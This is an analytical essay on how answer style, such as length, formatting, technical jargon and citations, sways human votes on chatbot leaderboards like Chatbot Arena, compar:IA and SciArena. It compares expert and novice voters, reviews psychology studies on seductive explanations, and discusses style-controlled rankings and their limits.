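Votes on a rewritten pair show how people respond to a style, but not why. Voters who know the subject can compare what the two answers claim, while others have to rely on signs of expertise, such as technical terms, a confident tone or citations. If voters use a style as a substitute for knowledge of the subject, it should have less effect on those who know the subject.

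### Ways to test the voters

The most direct check is to have experts judge a sample of the same answer pairs, without seeing the votes or the models' names. The analyst then needs to find out whether the voters favoured one style in the pairs where they disagreed with the experts. The overall rate of agreement is a poor measure of style's effect, because careless voting lowers it too.

Suppose that one answer in each of 400 pairs has clearly more technical wording, and that experts prefer the technical answer in 200 pairs and the plain one in the other 200. Voters disagree with the experts 40% of the time when the experts prefer the plain answer, and 25% of the time when they prefer the technical one. If the differences in quality are about equally large in both groups, careless voting would make the two rates equal. The gap of 15 points, with a margin of error of about 9, therefore suggests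 that voters favor technical wording more than the content justifies. Experts may favor it too, so they should mark errors and omissions in each answer before choosing.

When a question has a known correct answer, the analyst doesn't need an expert to judge the responses. The analyst takes pairs in which exactly one answer is right and counts how often voters choose it, separating the pairs where the wrong answer is more technical. But voters can often check the answers to such questions easily, so the result may not hold for harder ones.

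A site that asks voters about their knowledge can also estimate how the style effect changes with it. For each feature, this adds one term to the regression used for style control:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz + δkz))

As before, z is the standardised style difference. The voter's knowledge of the subject is k, with 0 as the average, and δ is the change in the style coefficient for each unit of k. If γ is positive and δ is negative, the style helps an answer less among voters who know more. The model ratings should also be free to differ between groups of voters, because experts may prefer certain models for reasons unrelated to style.

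Testing whether style affects experts and other voters differently takes many votes. If half the voters are experts, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups' style coefficients is twice the margin for a single coefficient estimated from all voters. Detecting a difference as large as the style effect itself therefore takes about four times as many votes as detecting the effect.

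An analyst who has no information about the voters can compare the style effect across subjects. If the effect is larger in medicine than in programming, where voters can run the code, that would fit the idea that people rely on style when they can't check the content. This evidence is weaker than information about the voters, because a style may also be more useful in one subject than in another.

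### Experts and non-experts on the same answers

In MultiPref, two experts and two non-experts judged each pair of answers, so differences between the answers cannot explain differences between the groups. Findeis and colleagues compared the choices on 10,000 pairs with a language model's labels for each trait. They split each group's judgements into two sets to see how much the results varied by chance. The table gives the strength of each association, using the same measure as for Chatbot Arena.

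| The answer … | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| uses more formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| is more concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

Experts favoured verbose answers less than non-experts did, by more than chance would explain. The intervals for formal language overlap, so the two groups may like it equally. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts follow simpler rules of thumb.

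If the experts' choices are the standard, only about a sixth of the association between non-experts' votes and verbosity is excess (0.06 of 0.37). The rest could reflect useful content in the longer answers or a preference for length that experts share. MultiPref therefore gives little support to the idea that longer answers win mainly because voters lack knowledge.

Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 samples from Search Arena to check that users weren't voting at random. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The margin of error is at least 9 percentage points. Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the person who wrote a prompt knows exactly what they wanted, so some of the disagreements may not be errors.

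Experts also make mistakes, which lowers agreement even when the users are right. If the experts picked the better answer 90% of the time, and their errors were unrelated to the users', 68% agreement would mean the users picked it about 73% of the time. Neither figure shows whether the users' errors favoured a particular style.

### Researchers' votes on SciArena

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena for questions about scientific literature, with 20,832 votes. For the first phase, the team recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and gave them an hour of training. When a second expert from a similar field judged 400 of the answer pairs, that expert agreed with the original voter 82% of the time. Researchers who judged the same pair again after at least two weeks made the same choice 94% of the time.

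The style effects were smaller than on Search Arena, and voters' response to irrelevant citations was reversed:

| Feature | SciArena coefficient | Search Arena coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.141 | 0.334 |
| Number of citations | 0.039 | 0.209 |
| Supporting citations | 0.155 | 0.29 |
| Irrelevant citations | −0.154 | 0.27 |

SciArena's figure for irrelevant citations also includes contradicting ones, which Search Arena counted separately. The researchers who voted on SciArena seem to have noticed whether a paper supported the claim, while Search Arena's users responded about equally to supporting and irrelevant sources. This would be expected if people who know the literature judge citations by their content, while others go by how many there are.

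However, the sites differ in other ways. SciArena prompts models to answer in plain text, then uses another model to make the formatting consistent. It also gives both models the same 30 extracts from papers, so neither can win by finding better sources. These rules may account for some of the difference. Isolating the effect of expertise would require researchers and ordinary users to vote on the same SciArena answers.

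The researchers who voted on SciArena do not seem to have disliked technical wording. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rating, and Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes comparing it with other strong models, mostly on engineering questions. They attributed its success to fuller explanations of the cited papers, more precise terminology, clearer structure and wider coverage. They were explaining the success of a model they already knew was winning, so their analysis does not isolate the effect of terminology. In 100 difficult or unexpected cases, they found answers that confused key terms or left out mechanisms and numbers. These voters may have found technical terms useful only when the model used them correctly.

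The public can also vote on SciArena. Three SciArena authors reviewed 150 of these votes and could not judge 17 because the subject was unfamiliar. Of the other 133, they considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong. They may have been more lenient because they were assessing votes already cast instead of choosing answers themselves. The 17 votes they could not judge show that being a researcher is not enough to judge answers to a question from another field.

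### Irrelevant neuroscience

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant scientific information makes a bad explanation more convincing. Participants read descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, and bad ones only restated it. Some of each kind also mentioned brain scans or brain regions, which added nothing to the reasoning.

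One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. The irrelevant addition was a claim that brain circuits involved in self-knowledge cause the effect.

The 81 novices rated explanations from −3 to 3. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised their average rating of bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16, but raised their average rating of good explanations by only 0.04. In a separate experiment, 22 students in a neuroscience class also rated bad explanations higher with neuroscience. The 48 experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying with the irrelevant neuroscience.

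Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the test online with 430 people. The irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings among people with less expertise. This effect shrank as expertise rose and, by the statistical model's coefficients, reached zero somewhere between a science degree and a doctorate in neuroscience. Although expertise seems to have protected people from the irrelevant neuroscience, experts were not clearly better than others at telling good explanations from bad ones.

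The effect also depends on the material. In the same team's classroom experiment, 887 biology and biochemistry students rated explanations of the finding about shared knowledge from −2 to 2. The good explanation scored 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it. Väth and colleagues cite Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild but highly significant effect among laypeople. A single set of prompts could therefore miss the effect or show its opposite.

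*Idea Technology and Ideology* describes a later experiment by Weisberg and others that is closer to a pairwise vote, because participants compared a good explanation directly with a bad one. They usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. In another experiment in the series, any reference to the brain had this effect, even without jargon. The appeal may therefore come from the kind of explanation rather than from technical vocabulary. Pictures did not increase the appeal in a study described in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites other work in which people preferred longer explanations and ones that gave a phenomenon an empty label.

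### Meaningless equations and needlessly long words

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested whether mathematics can impress people in the same way. The 200 participants all had postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research. They rated summaries of two published papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on how a criminal record affects job prospects. Eriksson added an equation from an unrelated paper to one summary, chosen at random. The table gives the average advantage of the summary with the equation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

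| Field of degree | Participants | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Only the last two figures are clearly different from zero. Among people with degrees in the humanities or social science, the advantage averaged 6.6, with a standard deviation of 21.2. If it followed a normal distribution, about 62% of them rated the summary with the equation higher. Participants who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as susceptible as those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suggests that people without mathematical skills find it hard to evaluate an equation, but notes that the groups may differ in other ways.

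In the first three of the five experiments in Oppenheimer's *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), more complex texts made their authors seem less intelligent. In one experiment, 71 Stanford students read extracts from graduate application essays and decided whether to admit the writers. Oppenheimer had replaced words in some versions with the longest synonyms in a thesaurus, and the students were less willing to admit the writers of those versions. A font that was hard to read had a similar effect, which suggests that readers judged authors more harshly when the text took more effort to read.

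### When these findings should apply to chatbots

These results are consistent if adding something impressive has a different effect from making the whole text harder to read. Weisberg and Eriksson added material to text that people could already follow, whereas Oppenheimer replaced ordinary words. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers with jargon, which also replaced ordinary words, and people chose the jargon version in only 21% of pairs. The irrelevant citations on Search Arena are more like Eriksson's equation, since readers could ignore them and still understand the answer.

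If this explanation is right, the cook would reject "the indicated mass attains 203" but might like the plain answer better with an added sentence saying that a strain gauge measures the load, which may be true but doesn't help anyone weigh flour. An experimenter could test this by comparing the plain answer separately with the reworded version and the longer one.

The neuroscience result should apply best when the voter is a layperson and the answer does not really explain anything. In the original study, good explanations gained almost nothing from the added neuroscience. The result is less relevant to programming instructions, which either work or fail when the voter tries them. The effect may also be weaker when the rival answer gives the missing reason, although the experiment with direct choices suggests that people can still pick the wrong explanation.

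Eriksson's result should apply when an answer contains a formula the voter cannot evaluate, for example in reply to a general question about diet or economics. The effect should be weaker for mathematical questions from people who understand the mathematics. Unlike most arena visitors, Eriksson's participants also did not choose the subjects they read about.

Oppenheimer's result should apply to arena votes when a long word has a short equivalent and the voter reads closely enough to notice the effort. Someone who skims may notice only that the answer looks learned. Oppenheimer's participants were judging the writers, while arena visitors choose between answers. A visitor may think the writer of a convoluted answer is showing off and still vote for the answer because it is more complete.

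### Experts and novices want different answers

An expert and a novice may vote differently because they have different needs, even if both judge the answers well. *I don't know anything about laptops!* (Schott, Hienert and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a chatbot that gave 251 people advice on buying a laptop. Some participants got only technical recommendations, such as how much memory to look for. Others also got a category such as "mid-range", a plain explanation of each component, or both. People rated their own knowledge of laptops before using the chatbot.

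Novices who got both categories and explanations with the technical recommendations rated the amount of information 3.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.10 for those who got the recommendations alone. They also rated how much they had learned higher, at 3.97 compared with 2.86. Of the novices who got no explanations, 60% later mentioned confusion about the components, compared with 34% of those who got both categories and explanations. Categories without explanations did not help. Novices benefited from having the technical terms explained, so a vote for an answer that explains them would be a reasonable judgement of its substance.

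The additions had no statistically significant effect on experts' ratings, but experts also rated the amount of information higher on average with both additions (3.96) than without them (3.26). Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment cannot rule out that experts liked the additions too.

Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, found that people may like answers above their own level. They had GPT-4 Turbo estimate the expertise of the user and the chatbot in 25,033 Bing Copilot conversations. It labelled 64% of users as novices, but about 77% of the chatbot's contributions as proficient or expert. Satisfaction was generally higher when the chatbot answered at a proficient or expert level, whatever the user's level.

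However, users wrote more when the chatbot's level matched theirs. Writing more can be a sign of interest or confusion. The study used a language model to infer users' satisfaction from the conversations. It also did not vary the chatbot's wording while keeping the content the same, so users may have liked the knowledge in the expert answers rather than the technical terms.

A small experiment by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, measured participants' performance as well as their opinions. An assistant gave novices plain, detailed steps and gave experts shorter answers with more jargon. Participants used this adapted version for one set of exam questions and an ordinary version for another. On questions where they consulted the assistant, novices averaged 56% with the adapted version and 49% with the ordinary one, and experts averaged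 74% and 68%. Intermediate users did worse with the adapted version, averaging 51% compared with 56%. The analysis included only 13 participants, so these differences may be due to chance. The design is still useful because it can show whether people do better with the style they prefer.

### Rankings for individual users

If people need different answers, they may also rank models differently. Gârbacea and colleagues compared the rankings of 115 Chatbot Arena users, who had each taken part in at least 25 comparisons, with the ranking based on everyone's votes. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the pooled one was 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 with Elo ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

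Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that many users have fundamentally different preferences, but the users had written an average of only 59 different prompts each, and the data covered 20 models. If each prompt led to one comparison, an average model appeared about six times for each user. A model that won all its comparisons would have no finite rating in an ordinary Bradley–Terry calculation. The same votes also gave very different correlations under the two methods, which suggests that the individual rankings are unstable.

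Splitting each user's votes in half and ranking the models in each half would show how much of the disagreement is real. If the two halves disagree as much as the user and the public do, the individual rankings are mostly noise. Drawing equally small samples from everyone's votes would show how low the correlation falls by chance. Until someone runs these checks, the correlation of 0.04 is weak evidence of deep differences in taste.

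### What voters' knowledge says about bias

A preference that is stronger among novices is a bias only if novices don't benefit from what they prefer. Novices who like answers that explain memory and processors may be judging well, whereas people who rate research higher because it includes a meaningless equation are making a mistake. Both preferences could produce the same coefficient in a regression, so experts should assess whether an answer would help the person who asked, not only whether they would want it themselves.

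The best evidence of bias would be that a style wins votes from people who cannot check the answer, loses its advantage among people who can, and does not help the first group complete their task. The neuroscience experiments come close to this because the added information was irrelevant by design. No study described here provides all of this evidence for technical wording in chatbot answers.

A style effect that persists among experts does not show that the style is useful, because experts can share a habit of favoring it and their expertise may not cover the question. Two users' rankings may also differ because the users need different answers, so a difference does not show that either user is biased.

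### Choices in collecting votes

The best-supported change is to recruit people who know the subject of the question, since both irrelevant neuroscience and meaningless mathematics had less effect on people trained in the relevant field. General education is a poor substitute, because everyone in Eriksson's mathematics experiment had a postgraduate degree, and those trained in other fields were still more affected. A short quiz or questions about relevant work would reveal more than asking people whether they are experts. Experts should also be able to skip questions outside their field. But if the intended users are novices, votes from experts alone would not show what those users prefer, so a site should record voters' knowledge and report the groups separately.

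Another option is to give raters written criteria. The instructions in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) rank following the request first and correctness second, ahead of formatting and clarity. Raters should search the internet when unsure, penalise unnecessary verbosity, and prefer an answer that expresses uncertainty when a question has no definite answer. These rules address several habits that could distort votes, but style still affects the decision because better formatting counts in an answer's favour. In one example pair, the winning answer is much longer, and the explanation praises its style, formatting and additional facts.

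HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before choosing between them. This lets an analyst select pairs with equal correctness scores and check whether the more complex answer tends to win. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so the choice reflects something the score misses, which might be a real difference in quality or a response to style.

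Scoring correctness and clarity separately helps reveal a style effect, but there is less evidence that it prevents one. Hosking and colleagues' experiment suggested that one person's overall impression can affect both scores. Having different people score correctness and clarity would avoid this.

The instructions for HelpSteer2-Preference don't allow a tie between acceptable answers. Wang and colleagues wanted to stop raters from avoiding a decision and make them look for small differences. Raters who find two answers otherwise equal are supposed to choose the shorter one. If 20% of pairs were true ties and raters would otherwise have split them evenly, this rule would raise the shorter answers' win rate by 10 percentage points. An analyst who didn't know about the rule could mistake this increase for the raters' own preference for concise answers.

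No one appears to have published a test of whether this tie rule improves judgements. SciArena instead lets people call a tie, which they did in 8% of votes, or reject both answers, which they did in 3%. These votes record the pairs in which neither answer seemed better.

High agreement among raters can also be misleading. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters' agreement beyond chance (κ) was initially 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar judgements for each pair and removed pairs with widely spread judgements, then to 0.878 after they removed pairs with no overall preference. These steps selected judgements that already agreed and did not make the raters better at finding errors. They could also remove pairs on which experts and novices had good reasons to disagree, so a study of voter knowledge should keep the original judgements.

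There is little evidence that giving people more time helps. Wu and Aji's crowd workers still seemed to miss major errors after a compulsory 20-second wait. Since everyone had to wait, the study cannot show whether the delay helped, and 20 seconds is not long enough to check several claims.

Access to sources may help voters who have the time and knowledge to use them. Both SciArena and Search Arena provide citations, but only SciArena's voters clearly favoured supporting citations over irrelevant ones. Links alone are therefore probably not enough. A site could show the relevant passage beside each claim and ask voters whether it supports the claim before they choose an answer.

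A site can test any of these changes by randomly assigning voters to the old or new procedure and showing both groups the same pairs of answers. It should measure both how often each group chooses the correct answer and how much style affects their votes. If a new rule reduces the effect of length but voters still miss the same errors, it has changed which answers they favour without improving their judgement of the content.

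## Adjusting a leaderboard for style, and reading the result

Style control produces a second ranking of models from the same votes. The raw ranking orders models by how well their answers did with voters. The adjusted ranking estimates what the order would be if the two answers in every comparison were equal on the listed style features. The two rankings can differ a great deal, and readers can easily mistake the difference for a measure of how much style fooled the voters.

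### What an adjustment subtracts

For each feature, a model loses roughly this many rating points:

points lost ≈ points per standard deviation × the model's average difference from its rivals, in standard deviations

On compar:IA, one standard deviation of MATTR, a measure of varied vocabulary, corresponded to 27 rating points. Adjusting for it therefore lowers a model's rating by about 27 points if its answers average one standard deviation above its rivals', and raises it by about the same amount if they average one below. These figures are approximate because the regression refits all the ratings together.

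The adjustment does not account for why the wording won votes. Suppose two models give repair advice. One has a varied vocabulary because it names each part correctly, and the other because it switches between "screw", "fastener" and "fixing" to avoid repeating a word. If both average one standard deviation above their rivals in vocabulary variety, both lose 27 points, although the first model's wording helped its readers and the second's may have confused them.

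A 27-point loss would have moved the leader of Arena's text leaderboard below tenth place on 22 November 2026, when the top ten models scored between 1,527 and 1,501 points. The models in seventh to tenth place were within 2 points of each other, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly report on the ranking. At 27 points per standard deviation, a model would lose 2 points if it exceeded its rivals by only 0.07 standard deviations. The 27-point figure comes from French votes on a different set of models, so it gives only a rough idea of the size of the problem on Arena.

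The leaderboard's margins of error account for chance in which votes came in, but not for how the scores might change if someone added another feature to the regression. In a slightly earlier version of the table, for example, Arena gave the second-placed model 1,522 points, plus or minus 5, and a rank spread of 1 to 3.

When an adjustment covers several features, the losses add up. In the thirteen-feature analysis of compar:IA, bold was worth 18 points and length 14, so a model one standard deviation above its rivals on vocabulary, bold and length would lose 59 points. A verbose model may lose much more, because its type-token ratio will usually be low, and a ratio one standard deviation below its rivals' would lower its score by another 53 points.

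### Rank changes on compar:IA

Zilinskas and colleagues first adjusted the French ranking for formatting alone. The correlation between raw and adjusted ratings was 0.985, but the ratings of 87 of the 116 models changed by a statistically significant amount. When they also adjusted for length and the language features, the correlation fell to 0.931, and 36 models moved by at least ten places.

A correlation of 0.931 between the raw and adjusted ratings still allows that much movement. The part of the adjusted ratings that the raw ones do not predict has a standard deviation equal to √(1 − 0.931²), or 0.365, of the adjusted ratings' standard deviation. If 116 ratings follow a bell curve, a shift of that size in the middle of the table crosses about 17 places. Reporting only the correlation between two rankings therefore makes an adjustment look smaller than it is for the models in the middle.

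The table shows some of the largest moves. The two adjustments use slightly different sets of votes.

| Model | Rank before and after adjusting for formatting | Places moved in the full adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 37 → 56 | down 48 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 9 → 33 | down 35 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 3 → 24 | down 33 |
| o4-mini | 76 → 63 | up 28 |
| GPT-5.3 | 45 → 27 | up 43 |

The models that fell use heavy formatting, and several of those that rose are more concise. The adjustment was bound to produce this pattern. Across all the models, the change in rating had a correlation of −0.98 with average formatting, so a model's fall reflects little more than how much bold type and how many lists and headers it uses. The fall is not separate evidence that the model had been winning votes it did not deserve.

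The raw and formatting-adjusted ratings favoured different models in only 5.3% of the votes (7,273 of 137,113). In those votes, the winning answer had more formatting 51.6% of the time and the losing answer 40.9% of the time. A model can fall 20 places and become the likely loser in only a few of its comparisons, because its raw rating was close to those of most of the models that overtook it.

Visitors to compar:IA see the adjusted ranking by default. The site describes the adjustment as removing the influence of length and formatting. On 27 July 2026, the live page listed 112 models, and switching style control on or off had these effects:

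| Model | Raw rank | Adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

Someone who expects GPT-5.3 to beat Mistral Medium will find the adjusted column more believable. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that this is only face validity, since the expectation comes from other rankings and prior beliefs. The same reader would probably expect Gemini 3.1 Pro to beat the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked ten places below Flash before the adjustment and fifteen places below it afterwards.

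### Rank changes on Chatbot Arena and SEAL Showdown

Arena's researchers introduced style control in 2024 in response to users who wondered why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and the Claude models so low. After adjusting for length and formatting, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with the then-current version of ChatGPT's model, and Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third. Those models are long out of date, but these changes in rank explain why many people came to take the adjusted ranking more seriously.

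Scale AI adjusted the SEAL Showdown rankings for three things, first separately and then together, so readers can see which adjustment changes a model's rank. The table gives the ranks of five of the thirteen models in September 2025.

| Model | Raw | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
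| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The final column combines the three adjustments, so it hides cases where they offset each other. OpenAI's o3 kept its original position because its gain from the Markdown adjustment cancelled its losses from the other two. The model often answered in plain text when its rivals used formatting, and voters seem to have marked it down for that. Gemini 2.5 Flash would rank third or tenth depending on which single feature the site adjusted for.

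Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell to seventh when the adjustment covered loading time alone, but only to third when it also covered length and Markdown. Long answers take longer to load, so if the regression omits length, the estimated effect of loading time probably includes some of the effect of length. The adjustment for loading time is also the hardest to defend, since it penalises a model for reasoning before it answers, even if the reasoning improves the answer.

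Ranks on SEAL Showdown can also jump because of how they are calculated. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so a small drop in score can separate it from several models at once and lower its rank by several places.

### Comparison with outside benchmarks

If style had been distorting the ranking, adjusting for it might bring the ranking closer to tests of ability that involve no human votes. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this with six individual benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They used Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the models. They matched only identical model versions, so some benchmarks had very few models in common with compar:IA.

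| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
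| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it on six, but every 95% interval for a change included zero. For the Epoch index, adjusting for formatting changed the correlation by −0.014 (95% interval −0.079 to +0.054), so the data are compatible with a ranking that became somewhat worse, became slightly better, or stayed equally good. The full adjustment changed it by −0.081 (−0.199 to +0.005), which is closer to evidence that the ranking became worse but doesn't establish it.

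All seven correlations could have fallen by chance, because the seven comparisons are far from independent. Each uses the same adjusted ranking and benchmark scores for many of the same models, so if the adjustment happened to misplace a few strong models, it could lower all seven correlations at once. If the comparisons were independent and each correlation were equally likely to rise or fall, the probability of all seven falling would be under 1%.

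The test also leaves out the most interesting cases. Epoch's index had no matching score for GPT-5.3, Mistral Medium 2508 or Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so the test can't show whether moving GPT-5.3 from 47th to first was an improvement.

More data would not fully solve the problem, because a benchmark correlation can fall even when an adjustment removes nothing but bias. Suppose that three things determine the ratings: a model's capability, voters' other tastes, and a bonus for formatting that is pure bias. Let capability, other tastes and formatting each have a variance of 1, let strong models format more (a correlation of 0.6), and let the bonus be half a point per unit of formatting. Other tastes are unrelated to the rest. The correlation of ratings with capability is then:

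- with the bonus, (1 + 0.5 × 0.6) / √(1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.6) = 0.77
- without the bonus, 1 / √2 = 0.71

The biased ratings track capability better because formatting happens to indicate which models are strong. Formatting would become useless as an indicator, or even misleading, once weak models learned to format the same way. Conversely, if headers help readers but are unrelated to skill at mathematics, removing their advantage could raise the correlation with a mathematics benchmark while making the ranking a poorer guide to which answers people find useful.

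Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the French rankings with Arena's rankings of 16 July 2026. Adjusting for formatting raised the correlation in all four comparisons, by between 0.008 and 0.072, but the intervals again included zero. The full adjustment lowered all four correlations, though only the fall of 0.082 against Arena's raw overall ranking was statistically significant. That ranking also comes from votes, so agreement with it could reflect voters' shared tastes as easily as their accuracy.

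This evidence suggests that adjusting for style changes what a ranking measures. No one has shown that it makes the ranking more accurate, so calling the adjusted ranking the "true" one goes beyond the evidence.

### What Arena adjusts for today

Arena releases its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, in a public dataset described in Arena's announcement. The rankings for web development, images and video come in only one version. The dataset also contains the history of each leaderboard.

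The adjusted version appears to be the default for text. The exception that Arena's changelog made for search in August 2025 would make little sense unless style control was the usual setting, and no entry up to 26 October 2026 reverses it. A report from a user of the dataset is weaker evidence. In *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti wrote that a model in the site's top ten was missing from the data, assuming that the site showed the adjusted ranking. The maintainer updated the data without correcting that assumption. To be certain, a reader can compare the ratings on the site with the two versions in the dataset for the same date.

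It is harder to establish which features the adjustment covers. The 2024 version covered length, headers, bold and lists. The current Arena FAQ confirms that the site extends the Bradley–Terry model for style control but does not list the features. The changelog, which according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* has recorded every update to the leaderboard's methodology since July 2025, mentions no new style feature. The two columns that Arena added in May 2026, for answers on the left and for models from the same organisation, deal with how the site presents a comparison, not how the answers are written.

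In its April 2025 post on sentiment, Arena promised to add control for tone and emoji to all categories soon. The changelog begins three months later, so it doesn't cover any changes made in between. The four original features are probably still the whole list, but tone and emoji may have been added.

None of these pages mentions technical wording, methodological detail or confident wording. If voters favor answers that sound expert, most of that advantage remains in Arena's adjusted ranking. The adjustment removes only the part associated with length or formatting, for example because detailed methods take up more space. If a model keeps its rank after style control, that rank therefore does not depend on length and formatting, but it may still depend on sounding like an expert.

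Outsiders can add the missing style variables. LMArena's open-source ranking package includes an example of the style-controlled leaderboard, and the company has released about 140,000 votes to use with it. An analyst could add a count of specialised terms, or the labels proposed earlier for unnecessary jargon and explicit steps, and see which models change rank.

### Correcting votes instead of ratings

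Style control subtracts an average effect from the ratings without changing any votes. Movva and colleagues instead relabelled some of the votes in Arena's data. They used the trait for refusals to find votes for harmful answers, then counted the refusal as the better answer. This improved safety by 37% on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, without reducing overall performance.

The correction was designed to clean training data, but it can also re-score a leaderboard. An analyst would reverse the votes judged to be wrong and refit the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If a model wins 50 of 100 votes against equally rated rivals, and the correction turns two of its losses into wins, its share rises to 52% and its rating by about 14 points.

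Adding a column for refusals to the regression would be cruder than relabelling, because it would compensate models for every refusal, including a refusal to explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife. Relabelling can compensate a model for refusing a dangerous request and let its loss stand when the request was harmless.

This approach requires somebody to decide which answer should have won. That is reasonable for instructions that could get someone hurt, but much less so for a wedding toast. It also replaces the voters' judgement openly, whereas style control does something similar less visibly, through a coefficient.

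To adjust for technical wording, an analyst could have subject experts review votes in which one answer was clearly more technical, and relabel only those where the winner contained a serious error that the loser avoided. The review must include votes that the plainer answer won, because checking only the technical winners could only lower the scores of models that write technically, however well people had voted.

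### The dispute over adjusting too much

With both a raw and a style-adjusted rating, readers can distinguish Li and colleagues' terse, correct model from their flowery, weaker one, which they can't do with a single rating. Adjustment also reduces the reward for tuning a model to win votes through the style features it covers. Critics accused Meta of tuning a version of Llama 4 Maverick for the arena in 2025.

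The main objection to adjusting for style is that it can remove credit a model has earned, such as credit for the completeness of a longer answer. Zilinskas and colleagues accept this, so they keep their formatting adjustment separate from the one that includes length. They recommend that sites publish both rankings and describe the adjustment as a choice about what to remove, not as a way to find the one correct ranking.

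A partial solution is to adjust only for features that a program could remove without changing the content. A site could then adjust for bold type and decorative emoji, but not for methodological detail or length, since shortening an answer means deciding what to leave out. Technical wording is harder to classify, because replacing a specialised term is sometimes harmless but sometimes removes information, such as a diagnosis.

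Sites can also deal with formatting before people vote. SciArena standardises the layout of its answers, so voters have fewer layout differences to respond to and the leaderboard needs less adjustment afterwards. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that arenas either do this or vary the formatting at random, which would let them measure its effect directly. With a standard layout, though, a model gets no credit for choosing one that suits the question.

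Other critics say adjustment does too little because it misses every feature that nobody listed. In principle, this is easy to fix by adding columns. Li and colleagues point out that these could include words associated with refusal, or features that a model extracts automatically. But each new column could also remove something useful. In the extreme case, an analyst could add a column for correctness, and the ratings would then compare the models as if they had all been equally right.

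Adding correctness to the regression gives a better style coefficient but makes the model ratings useless. Fitting in two stages avoids this problem. The first stage estimates the style coefficient with correctness included. The second holds that coefficient fixed and refits the ratings without the correctness column, so a model keeps the votes it won by being right and loses only those associated with style.

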